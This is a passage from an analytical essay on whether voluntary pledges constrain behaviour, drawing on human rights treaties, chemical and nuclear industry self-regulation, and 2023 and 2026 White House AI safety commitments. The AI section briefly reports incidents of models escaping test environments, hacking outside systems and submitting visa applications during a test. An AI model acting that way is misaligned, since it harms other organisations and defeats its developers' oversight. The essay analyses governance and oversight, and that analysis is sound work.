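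David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov challenged the new scores in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018). According to PoliSciData's *Human Rights Scores Depend on Model Assumptions, Not Reality*, Fariss's method still produced an improving trend when they replaced the data on common abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, with random numbers. When they let every kind of abuse count equally, the trend disappeared. The improvement therefore seems to come largely from rarer, more extreme events. Governments may well have carried out fewer massacres without changing how people are treated in police cells, which is the torture convention's main concern. Fariss defended the upward trend in a 2019 reply.

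Even the sign of the average effect is therefore in doubt. The finding that treaties are associated with more repression now looks unreliable, because it may result from the way monitors work. But Fariss's positive result is not firm evidence that the treaties caused the improvement, because even with more accurate scores we can't tell why some governments ratified and others didn't.

### Constraining or screening

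The clearest debate about selection concerns a monetary treaty rather than a human rights treaty. Countries that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict current payments abroad, such as payments for imports. Members decide when to accept it and can't formally withdraw afterwards. The IMF doesn't directly reward members that accept or punish those that don't.

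Simmons studied this commitment in *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), with data on 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in about 26 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for other countries. Much of that gap reflected other differences between the two groups. After allowing for the differences she could measure, Simmons found that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. She thought governments kept their word because investors would think less of them if they didn't.

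In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Von Stein (2005) offered another reading of the same data. Suppose half of all countries restrict payments one year in ten and the other half eight years in ten, whether or not they sign. If only the first half signs, signatories will restrict payments far less often than the rest, even though signing changes nothing. In the real data, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent over roughly the last four years before they signed, so they were already acting like signatories by the time they signed.

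Some of what sets signatories apart, such as a government's commitment to open markets, is hard to measure. Von Stein dealt with this through two linked equations. A country signs if

*s* + *u* > 0,

where *s* stands for its measured reasons for signing and *u* for the unmeasured ones. It restricts payments if

*r* + *e* > 0,

where *r* and *e* are its measured and unmeasured reasons for doing so. If *u* and *e* are unrelated, an ordinary comparison with the right controls gives a fair estimate of the treaty's effect. If a high *u* tends to go with a low *e*, the same hidden qualities lead a country both to sign and to leave payments alone, and the ordinary comparison wrongly credits the treaty with the result. Von Stein estimated the correlation at −0.53 among signatories. After correcting for it, she found that signing made restrictions 13 points less likely in the first year after a country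 had lifted them, and made almost no difference after that.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, answered that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. Those that sign mostly expect to comply, but signing gives them more to lose by breaking the treaty when compliance becomes awkward. Some may also reform early because they plan to sign, so part of the change before signature may be an effect of the treaty too.

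They also found a technical fault in von Stein's signing equation. One variable was nonzero only for countries that had already signed, so it predicted signing perfectly, which makes estimates from this type of model unreliable. When they ran her model without the correction for hidden differences, the estimated effect one year after the last restriction was 16 points, compared with 13 points with it. Most of the gap between von Stein's estimate and Simmons's original 27 points therefore came from other choices, especially how the two models handled the passage of time.

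For their own estimate, Simmons and Hopkins tried to match 66 countries that had recently signed with similar countries that hadn't. They found good matches for between 42 and 47 of them, with the same history of restrictions and similar trade, growth and use of IMF credit. In the year after signing, the signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments (95 per cent confidence interval 4 to 43).

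Simmons and Hopkins made the stronger statistical argument, but their estimate is imprecise, and matching can't remove unmeasured differences. The IMF also generally kept countries from signing until they removed their restrictions, so good conduct around the time of signing may reflect this requirement as much as the promise. Any effect of signing could also depend on who was in office. In *When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (2009), Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and T. Camber Warren found that a shift in the governing party's politics, to the left or the right, affected whether a country kept complying.

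Screening can help anyone who has to judge a promise. A country usually had to open up its payments before it could accept Article VIII, and a government that didn't intend to keep them open would rarely have done so. Accepting the article therefore revealed something about a government's intentions, even if it constrained nobody. Ratifying a human rights treaty normally requires no such effort, so Iraq was able to ratify five of the six core treaties by 1994, a year in which Amnesty International reported extreme and systematic repression there. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that promises outside testing after giving testers access reveals more about its intentions than one that promises to arrange access later. But such a promise is evidence about the developer at the time it was made, and that evidence goes out of date if the developer's leaders or finances change.

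### Agreements with penalties

Trade agreements allow a more direct comparison of promises with and without coercion behind them. In *Trading Human Rights* (2005), Hafner-Burton divided agreements that mention human rights into hard and soft. Under a hard agreement, such as the European Union's association agreements with Mediterranean countries, a government can lose trade benefits for violating the rights it lists. A soft agreement, such as the treaty of the West African Economic and Monetary Union, endorses human rights without making any benefit depend on them. Hafner-Burton studied 177 states from 1972 to 2002 and found that members of hard agreements often became less repressive, while soft agreements and ordinary human rights treaties brought no systematic improvement.

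She attributed the difference to how each kind of agreement influences a repressive ruler. Persuasion has to change what the ruler wants, which is slow, and rulers who stay in power through fear have strong reasons not to listen. The threat of losing a market works on rulers who still want to repress, and it may work without being carried out. This is good evidence for the power claim, since the European Union is much stronger than most of the countries it signs these agreements with.

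But the selection problem affects hard agreements too, and probably more severely. Spilker and Böhmelt (2013), in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited*, objected that earlier work had neglected how states come to join such agreements. A government that expects to torture people has a reason to avoid an agreement that would penalise it for doing so, and no such reason to avoid a soft one. Members of hard agreements could therefore have better records even if the penalties did not change their behaviour.

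The broadest comparison of treaties is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as the project's leader wrote for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 quantitative studies and pooled the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects. For other treaties, an enforcement mechanism was the only design choice that seemed capable of making them work better. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a policy brief by Poirier and Hoffman, recommends such mechanisms for environmental treaties, among others.

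This is weaker support for the power claim than it appears, because researchers in this field use "enforcement" more broadly than the claim does. The protocol for a related review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming" as examples, the last of which is a social sanction. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* reports that Hoffman and colleagues also found signs that successful treaties work more through socialisation and norms than through slow legal processes. Reciprocity and reputation could also explain part of the success of trade and finance treaties, since a government that shuts out foreign goods can expect others to shut out its own, and one that blocks payments scares off investors.

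Pooling many studies also can't remove an error that most of them share. If Fariss is right about the monitors, human rights treaties have done better than the pooled results suggest. Some individual findings deserve particular caution. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reported, from the same review, that the convention on the rights of the child had probably increased child labour. Nearly every state had ratified that convention within about a decade, so there were hardly any non-members to compare with members.

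### Promises in other people's hands

The evidence best supports a mechanism in which a government makes a promise, perhaps insincerely, and people inside the country who already wanted the promised conduct use the promise against the government. They no longer have to argue that torture or censorship is wrong, because they can point out that the government has already said so.

In the best-known case, the Soviet Union and its allies signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975, chiefly to win acceptance of Europe's post-war borders. The Act was not a treaty, but it included a passage on human rights. The next year the physicist Yuri Orlov and other dissidents set up a group in Moscow to document violations. In January 1977, Czechoslovak dissidents published Charter 77, which cited the Act and the two UN covenants that their government had ratified. Daniel Thomas's *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) argues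 that such groups helped to bring down communist rule. They certainly made the pledge more troublesome than its signatories had expected. But the Soviet police arrested Orlov within a year, the Moscow group disbanded in 1982, and it is hard to separate the dissidents' contribution from the effects of economic decline and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms.

Other research fits the same account. Yonatan Lupu's *Best Evidence* (2013) found that joining the covenant on civil and political rights improved freedom of speech, assembly, association and religion, but did not reduce torture or political killing. Lupu's explanation was that courts need evidence, which is harder to get for torture and killing. A judge can read a censorship order, but torturers work in private and their victims may not survive to testify. Cosette Creamer and Beth Simmons, in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), studied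 the reports that governments must submit to the torture convention's committee and found that the reporting process reduced torture. The committee can't punish anyone, but local organisations can use each review to submit a rival account, newspapers can cover it, and members of parliament can ask questions about it.

The role of courts weakens this evidence against the power claim. When a country's judges strike down an interrogation rule, they compel the government to change, even though no foreign state is involved. Simmons's results therefore show that a promise can work without a stronger state behind it, but not that it can work without anyone able to compel compliance. The Helsinki groups had no court that would listen to them, so their case tests this more directly, but it is also much harder to measure.

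Employees and outsiders could use a company's promises much as citizens use human rights treaties. An engineer who thinks a model isn't ready can cite a published commitment when a manager wants to release it, and so defend company policy instead of a personal opinion. Directors, investors, large customers and outside researchers can do the same. Some of them might also sue over a misleading public statement, which would involve coercion, as human rights lawsuits do. All of them need a promise specific enough to quote and a way to find out whether the company has kept it. Regular public reports would help them find out, as they seem to have done for torture.

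If companies resemble countries here, a promise should matter most when people inside the company disagree about safeguards. It adds little if the leaders already want the safeguards, and nobody can use it if the leaders can silence or dismiss anyone who objects. Employees also have less reason to hold a company to its promise than people who fear torture have to hold their government to a treaty. Those people gain directly when the government keeps its word, but employees who own shares in an AI developer may lose money when it delays a model, and most of the people a dangerous model would harm don't work there.

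## Chemical makers and nuclear plants: two industries that policed themselves

The treaty evidence concerns governments, which can ignore a UN committee more easily than a company can ignore its customers or insurers. The American chemical and nuclear power industries offer a closer comparison for AI developers. In each, companies frightened by a disaster promised one another that they would do more than the law required.

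After a reactor partially melted down at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. The chemical industry began policing itself some years after December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little to protect its own reputation.

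### A code that members marked themselves

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted the Responsible Care programme in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output, accepted ten principles and six codes of practice covering pollution, process safety, employee health, transport, the handling of products after sale, and relations with neighbours. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution limits for plants. The pollution code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", and King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this by using less paper in its offices.

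Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. No outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one. Its board consisted of executives from the member companies, and antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The main remaining pressure was social, since companies that lagged had to face the others at the association's many meetings.

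A company with a poor record could also use membership as cover, much as Hathaway suspected some governments of using human rights treaties. Outsiders would find it harder to distinguish the company from its cleaner rivals, and after an accident it could tell a court that it had followed accepted practice.

### Pollution, accidents and audits

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Federal law required these plants to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they released. Because some chemicals are far more harmful than others, King and Lenox divided each release by the size of spill that requires an emergency report, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol would score 10 + 1 = 11. They predicted each plant's score from its number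 of employees and its branch of the industry, and counted a score above the prediction as poor performance.

Members started out dirtier than comparable non-members, the reverse of the usual selection problem. In the main model, they also improved more slowly. When King and Lenox gave each company its own baseline, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. But that version relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss an effect in either direction.

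Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, did more to separate the effect of the code from the effect of what kind of company joined. Suppose Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then requires less extra work, because Dow has to do some of it anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana comes under the code too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed. Cases like this help show how membership itself affects a plant.

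In the raw figures, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year in the 1990s, compared with 2.6 per cent for non-members. This advantage disappeared after the correction for self-selection. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 per cent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel three to four years of progress.

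That figure is less certain than it looks. An earlier draft reported an increase of only 7 to 9 per cent, and only in some versions of the model. The method also assumes that pressure in New Jersey affects pollution in Louisiana only through the code. If Dow moved its dirtiest work south to escape the pressure, pollution in Louisiana would rise and the model would wrongly count the increase as an effect of Responsible Care. Still, two teams using different methods looked for a reduction in pollution and neither found one.

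The result for accidents was the reverse. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a fall of 69 per cent. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave a lower estimate of 0.66. The most likely reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while its neighbours breathe most of its emissions. A company that already wants to prevent explosions mainly needs to learn how, and a trade association is well placed to spread that knowledge.

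By 2002, government rules covered 75 per cent of the activities in the original codes, up from 13 per cent in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). The association overhauled the programme that year, and from 2005 it required members to hire independent auditors. The final version of the 2013 paper (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that the audits had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. But the auditors checked only whether a company had a system for setting and reviewing its goals, not whether it met any particular level of emissions. The studies therefore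 provide little evidence about how well audits would work for commitments with numerical targets.

### Inspection by other companies' engineers

Every company licensed to run an American nuclear plant belongs to INPO. The institute has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). Teams that include engineers from other companies visit each plant, watch people work, and compare what they see with standards that often go beyond federal rules. They then present their findings to the company's leaders, and INPO sums up the plant's performance in a single number.

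INPO keeps its reports and ratings from the public, partly so that plant workers will speak frankly, but it shares ratings within the industry. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO, describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives each company's latest ratings, by name. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes a nuclear executive as saying that chief executives "are really challenged by their peers" over their results and their plans to improve.

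A bad rating can also raise what a company pays for insurance, because the companies insure their plants through a collective insurer that receives INPO's reports. If a company still does not respond, INPO's head takes the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down, backs up INPO's oversight. In the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO commits to making sure the NRC finds out if INPO learns that a company has broken federal rules and not reported it.

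### Peach Bottom

These procedures did not work well at Peach Bottom, a plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. After an inspection in December 1984, INPO warned the company's leaders that performance was declining. A year later it gave the plant its worst rating, a 5, and INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". By late 1986 the rating had improved only to 4. The company had already arranged for its insurer to see INPO's reports.

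The company did hire engineers from General Electric to make the operators more professional. The engineers found the operators' conduct so bad that they complained to managers, and when that achieved nothing, they went to the regulator. On 24 March 1987, the NRC received a report of operators asleep in the control room, and it ordered a shutdown a week later.

INPO's strongest intervention came after that. In January 1988, Pate sent the company's board a letter that described video games and paper-ball fights in the control room and called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He complained that the company had punished the operators but apparently nobody at headquarters, and asked it to show the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC that month (Austin, 1988) and resigned within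 days. The chief executive retired in April. A chronology published by TMIA, a campaign group, attributes both departures to INPO's criticism. The reactors stayed shut until 1989, which cost the company about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

King and Lenox write that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. They don't name the plant, but at Peach Bottom the NRC ordered the shutdown before INPO showed it the assessment. INPO's inspections worked, since it had diagnosed the trouble more than two years before the shutdown. But its private pressure was not enough to get the company's leaders to act, and they seem to have lost their jobs over its criticism only once the NRC was keeping the plant shut.

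### Shared fate and the regulator

Rees's title refers to the idea that a serious accident at any nuclear plant could turn the public and Congress against all of them, making every company a hostage of the worst one. "The industry knows we sink or swim together," a utility chief told Claims Journal. On this explanation, nuclear companies policed themselves well because they shared a fate.

But chemical companies were also harmed by one another's accidents. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that one chemical company's accident did more harm to the others after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the industry had set up a body to regulate itself. Members would have welcomed this reduction in harm whether or not they polluted less. They shared a reputation, and as King and Lenox observe, a trade association can protect a reputation by influencing public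 opinion instead of reducing pollution.

Shared fate also gives the worst company little reason of its own to change. Suppose a safety measure costs one company 10 and saves the industry 100 in expected losses, spread evenly. The company gets back about 4.5 in an industry of 22, INPO's current membership, and about 0.6 in an industry of 180, so in neither case would it pay for the measure out of self-interest. But the other 21 nuclear companies would gain about 95 between them if they could make it pay, and they are few enough to organise inspections. This explains why the industry built INPO and lends it staff, but not why a stubborn company would obey. Philadelphia Electric shared the industry's fate throughout the years when INPO's warnings failed to fix Peach Bottom.

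The regulator's power to close plants explains that part better. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and everyone in the industry knew that it could close a plant. Even the pressure from the insurer rests partly on law, because the NRC requires operators to carry property insurance. Chemical companies also had regulators, but the codes were not law, and no agency could close a plant for a poor score under Responsible Care. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of the programme, suggested that most companies may comply voluntarily only if the minority who would otherwise free-ride are forced to follow the code.

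The comparison therefore gives some support to the claim that norms only follow power. But INPO also had proper inspections, fewer members, and members that mostly did not compete, and any of these could explain part of the difference. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed specific safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Persuasion was enough in those cases, but the companies also knew that the NRC could have ordered the same thing.

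### What the promises cost and changed

Responsible Care let each company decide how much to sacrifice, so compliance could cost almost nothing. INPO sometimes asked for large sacrifices. A company that closed a reactor on INPO's advice would have faced expenses like those of Philadelphia Electric, which paid about $5 million a month for replacement electricity alone while Peach Bottom was shut.

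Those closures are the best evidence that INPO changed what companies did. Its effect on the whole industry is harder to establish than Responsible Care's, because every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare. INPO reports that accident rates and radiation doses are near record lows and that the typical plant is available more than 93 per cent of the time. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and companies would have wanted some of this improvement anyway because a reliable plant earns more. Responsible Care probably reduced accidents, which members had their own interest in preventing, but there is no good evidence that it reduced pollution, which was often not in their interest to cut.

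INPO also survived when cooperation became harder. From the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets, and some nuclear plants had to compete on price. No operator left INPO, and in July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced reactor developer to join (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). The NRC remained in place throughout, so INPO's survival does not show that it could have worked without a regulator. Responsible Care has also lasted, but its members set their own targets and so have little reason to leave.

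### Rivals as inspectors

Frontier developers, like nuclear operators, are few and to some extent share a fate, since a disaster involving one company's model could lead to hostile laws for all of them. But a developer can also profit from a rival's disgrace, because many of the rival's customers can switch quickly. In the 1980s a household in Philadelphia could not buy its electricity from another utility, so utilities elsewhere lost no customers by teaching Philadelphia Electric to run a reactor. An AI engineer on loan to inspect a competitor would see valuable secrets, which the competitor would have strong reason to hide. Proposals for an AI industry standards body have to address this problem, perhaps by using inspectors who don't work for any developer. They also have to address antitrust law, which helped to weaken Responsible Care.

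The second condition holds even less well. Governments have some ways to stop a dangerous model, but no American agency licenses frontier developers and keeps inspectors on their premises, as the NRC does at nuclear plants. A private inspector who found the equivalent of sleeping operators would have no obvious regulator like the NRC to call.

The failure of an AI safety code would also be harder to prove. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made both members and non-members report their emissions, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers have no common measure of harm as clear as pounds of arsenic released. A code for AI could do as little as Responsible Care did for pollution, and its members could still point to their own improvement, as the chemical companies did.

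## Promises to the White House in 2023 and 2026

AI companies made their first large set of joint safety promises to the White House in July 2023. Unlike the chemical plants, they had no legal duty to report their results, so outsiders had to judge whether they kept their promises mostly from what the companies chose to publish.

### Eight commitments in three rounds

In May 2023 President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress the companies' responsibility for safety, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In July those four companies and Amazon, Inflection and Meta agreed to eight commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and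 Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies promised to red-team their models, having staff and outside experts try to make a model do something harmful, such as help with a biological weapon. They agreed to share what they learned about dangers with one another and with governments, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also agreed to guard their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief who copied the weights could run the model. The companies also promised to mark AI-made audio and images, publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do, study social harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

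The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), covered only models more powerful overall than any yet released. Read literally, it did not cover a new model that only equalled GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best, so it also applied to companies behind the frontier. Signatories said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. The White House set up no system to check whether they kept them.

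### Scoring the promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators. Each was a phrase from the commitments that a company either satisfied or didn't. The team searched documents that the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024, and excluded leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They disagreed on 117, nearly a quarter, partly because the commitments were vague. The whole team then settled the disputed scores.

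The commitment to protect model weights, for example, has three indicators. OpenAI earned one point for describing a secure research environment for its models and another for describing controls on who could access the weights. It earned no point for the third indicator because the researchers found no public evidence of a programme to detect threats from its own staff. Its score was therefore 67 per cent, and no company did better. Anthropic also scored 67 per cent. It described an insider-threat programme but did not show that it restricted the weights to staff who needed them.

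Companies scored 52 per cent on average over all 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent (25 points out of 30), Anthropic second with 80, and Apple last with 13. The average for the commitment to protect model weights was only 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. In one version of the study, a table gives Palantir full marks for this commitment, which would raise the average to 23 per cent, but the text lists Palantir among the zeros.

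The overall scores count every indicator equally, so public reporting, which has seven, makes up nearly a quarter of the total, and protecting model weights only a tenth. Companies that made no audio or images also got full credit on the commitment to mark such content as AI-generated. Cohere, whose models produced text, earned 4 of its 13 points this way. Without that commitment, its score falls from 43 per cent to 35 per cent (9 points out of 26).

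Some of the results look like the shallow compliance that Downs and colleagues described. All 16 companies published accounts of what their models could do, which is also good advertising. They all met the indicator on joining a safety forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government, by letting the institute test their models. But cost doesn't explain every result. Paying outsiders to report flaws is cheap for a company the size of Nvidia, and a reward programme works better when people know about it. Yet companies averaged only 34 per cent on that commitment, and eight of them, including Nvidia, scored zero.

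The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September signatories 45 per cent. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring ended, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's ordinary practices were already closer to what the commitments required. The individual scores support this explanation. The six July signatories that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37 per cent, below the September average. Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, which may be part of the reason. The kind of company that signed therefore seems to matter more than when it signed, which is another instance of the selection problem.

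### Disclosure, conduct and effect

These scores measure what companies disclosed. OpenAI may well have monitored for insider threats in 2024 without describing how, and any company has good reason to keep the details of how it protects its model weights secret. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each indicator on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more.

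The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. OpenAI's score of 83 per cent and the companies' score of 17 per cent on security therefore don't measure how much of what they promised they actually did.

The study also has no baseline, so it can't show how much of any company's score resulted from signing. Researchers could estimate this better by scoring what the companies had published by June 2023, and by scoring a developer that never signed, such as the French company Mistral. Wang and colleagues suggest that future signatories report after six months on what they did, partly to show whether the promise changed their behavior.

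The Frontier Model Forum may be an effect of the commitments. Under the July text, companies were to set up or join a body that would develop shared safety standards, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the forum within a week. But four rivals can hardly have organised it that quickly, so they had probably planned it before they signed, perhaps because of their talks with the White House or perhaps for their own reasons.

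It is also unclear whether the practices lasted. The study's evidence stops three weeks before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, when the Biden administration, which had asked for the promises, was still in power. On his return, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI but left the voluntary commitments alone.

### The accord of September 2026

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by the time Trump asked the companies for promises, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (Euronews, 2026) describes heavy pressure for regulation from the public and lawmakers.

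Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly pitched the accord to Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). If so, Meta chose the first terms of an accord that was supposed to restrain it, and it is unlikely to have proposed any it couldn't accept. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, although both had signed in 2023. Of the six companies that signed, only Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, had made no promise in 2023.

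News reports give the document two names. Mascellino calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) uses the same name. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) gives as the title of the signed document. Both names refer to the same document, since they appear with the same date, six companies and four layers of control.

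The first layer is a company's own controls. They monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intended, and they cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also keep the model from hacking other systems, a clause plainly written in response to the recent incidents. In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

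The accord contains both an opinion and a promise. The text uses "should" for companies setting up these layers, although the Free Press Journal's report has "must". "Should" expresses a view about how the whole industry ought to behave, which a company can sincerely hold while doing nothing for a year. The signatories also committed themselves to the measures whether or not a law followed.

A bigger weakness was that the accord's terms were too loose to break easily. The September text set no deadline, so a company without an auditor could always say it was still looking for one. It named no penalty. It also required no public reports, so outsiders would learn an auditor's findings only if the company or an insider disclosed them. On public reporting, the accord was weaker than the 2023 commitments.

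The audits may also be undemanding, because each company designs its own controls and the auditor checks that they work as the company intended. A company that sets itself a low standard and meets it would pass. Responsible Care's audits had this weakness too, while INPO held every nuclear plant to common standards. The accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop AI safety standards, and the audits would become more useful if auditors applied them.

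### Deadlines for December and January

Trump's government has since set up an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In October it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force took its first action in response to an Anthropic model submitting visa applications during a test.

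On 3 December the six signatories and the task force agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The parties also had not fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report.

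LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls these deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one, so "voluntary" seems more accurate. The dates are still an improvement because they make it possible to catch a company breaking its promise. From 1 January, a journalist, an investor or an employee can ask each of the six to name its auditor. Human rights treaties seem to work best when people can use them this way.

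Meeting the deadlines would still show little about whether norms can bind without coercion. Hiring an auditor costs a company the size of Google almost nothing, and a developer that already has a safety team can present it as the new one. The companies would face a sacrifice later, if an auditor found a serious fault just before a release and the company had to choose between fixing it and beating a rival to market. The companies agreed to the dates at a meeting with government officials, who had already said what they would not tolerate. If all six comply, fear of those officials would explain their compliance about as well as the promise would.

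### A start or a substitute

Zuckerberg defended the accord by telling reporters that "this is a start", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the same phrase. The accord mentions possible future laws, which gives this reading some support. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Juan Londono (2026) wrote that the document was "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. There is a reasonable case for experimenting before legislating, because if six companies hire auditors and some of the audits turn out to be useless, lawmakers will know more about what to require.

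David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, seemed to regard the matter as settled, and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu reports. According to Duball, Trump continued to oppose federal legislation and Congress was deadlocked. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. He argued that the companies decide how much risk to take while the public bears the consequences, and that hiring an auditor does not change that.

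News on the day of the signing also gave reason to doubt the second layer. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team can't do much if it finds a problem and its superiors ignore it, as INPO's inspectors learned at Peach Bottom. The accord addresses this by letting the board committee communicate directly with the people running the controls and with the auditors. Whether that helps will depend on how willing the directors are to overrule a chief executive who wants to release a model.

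### Too many pledges

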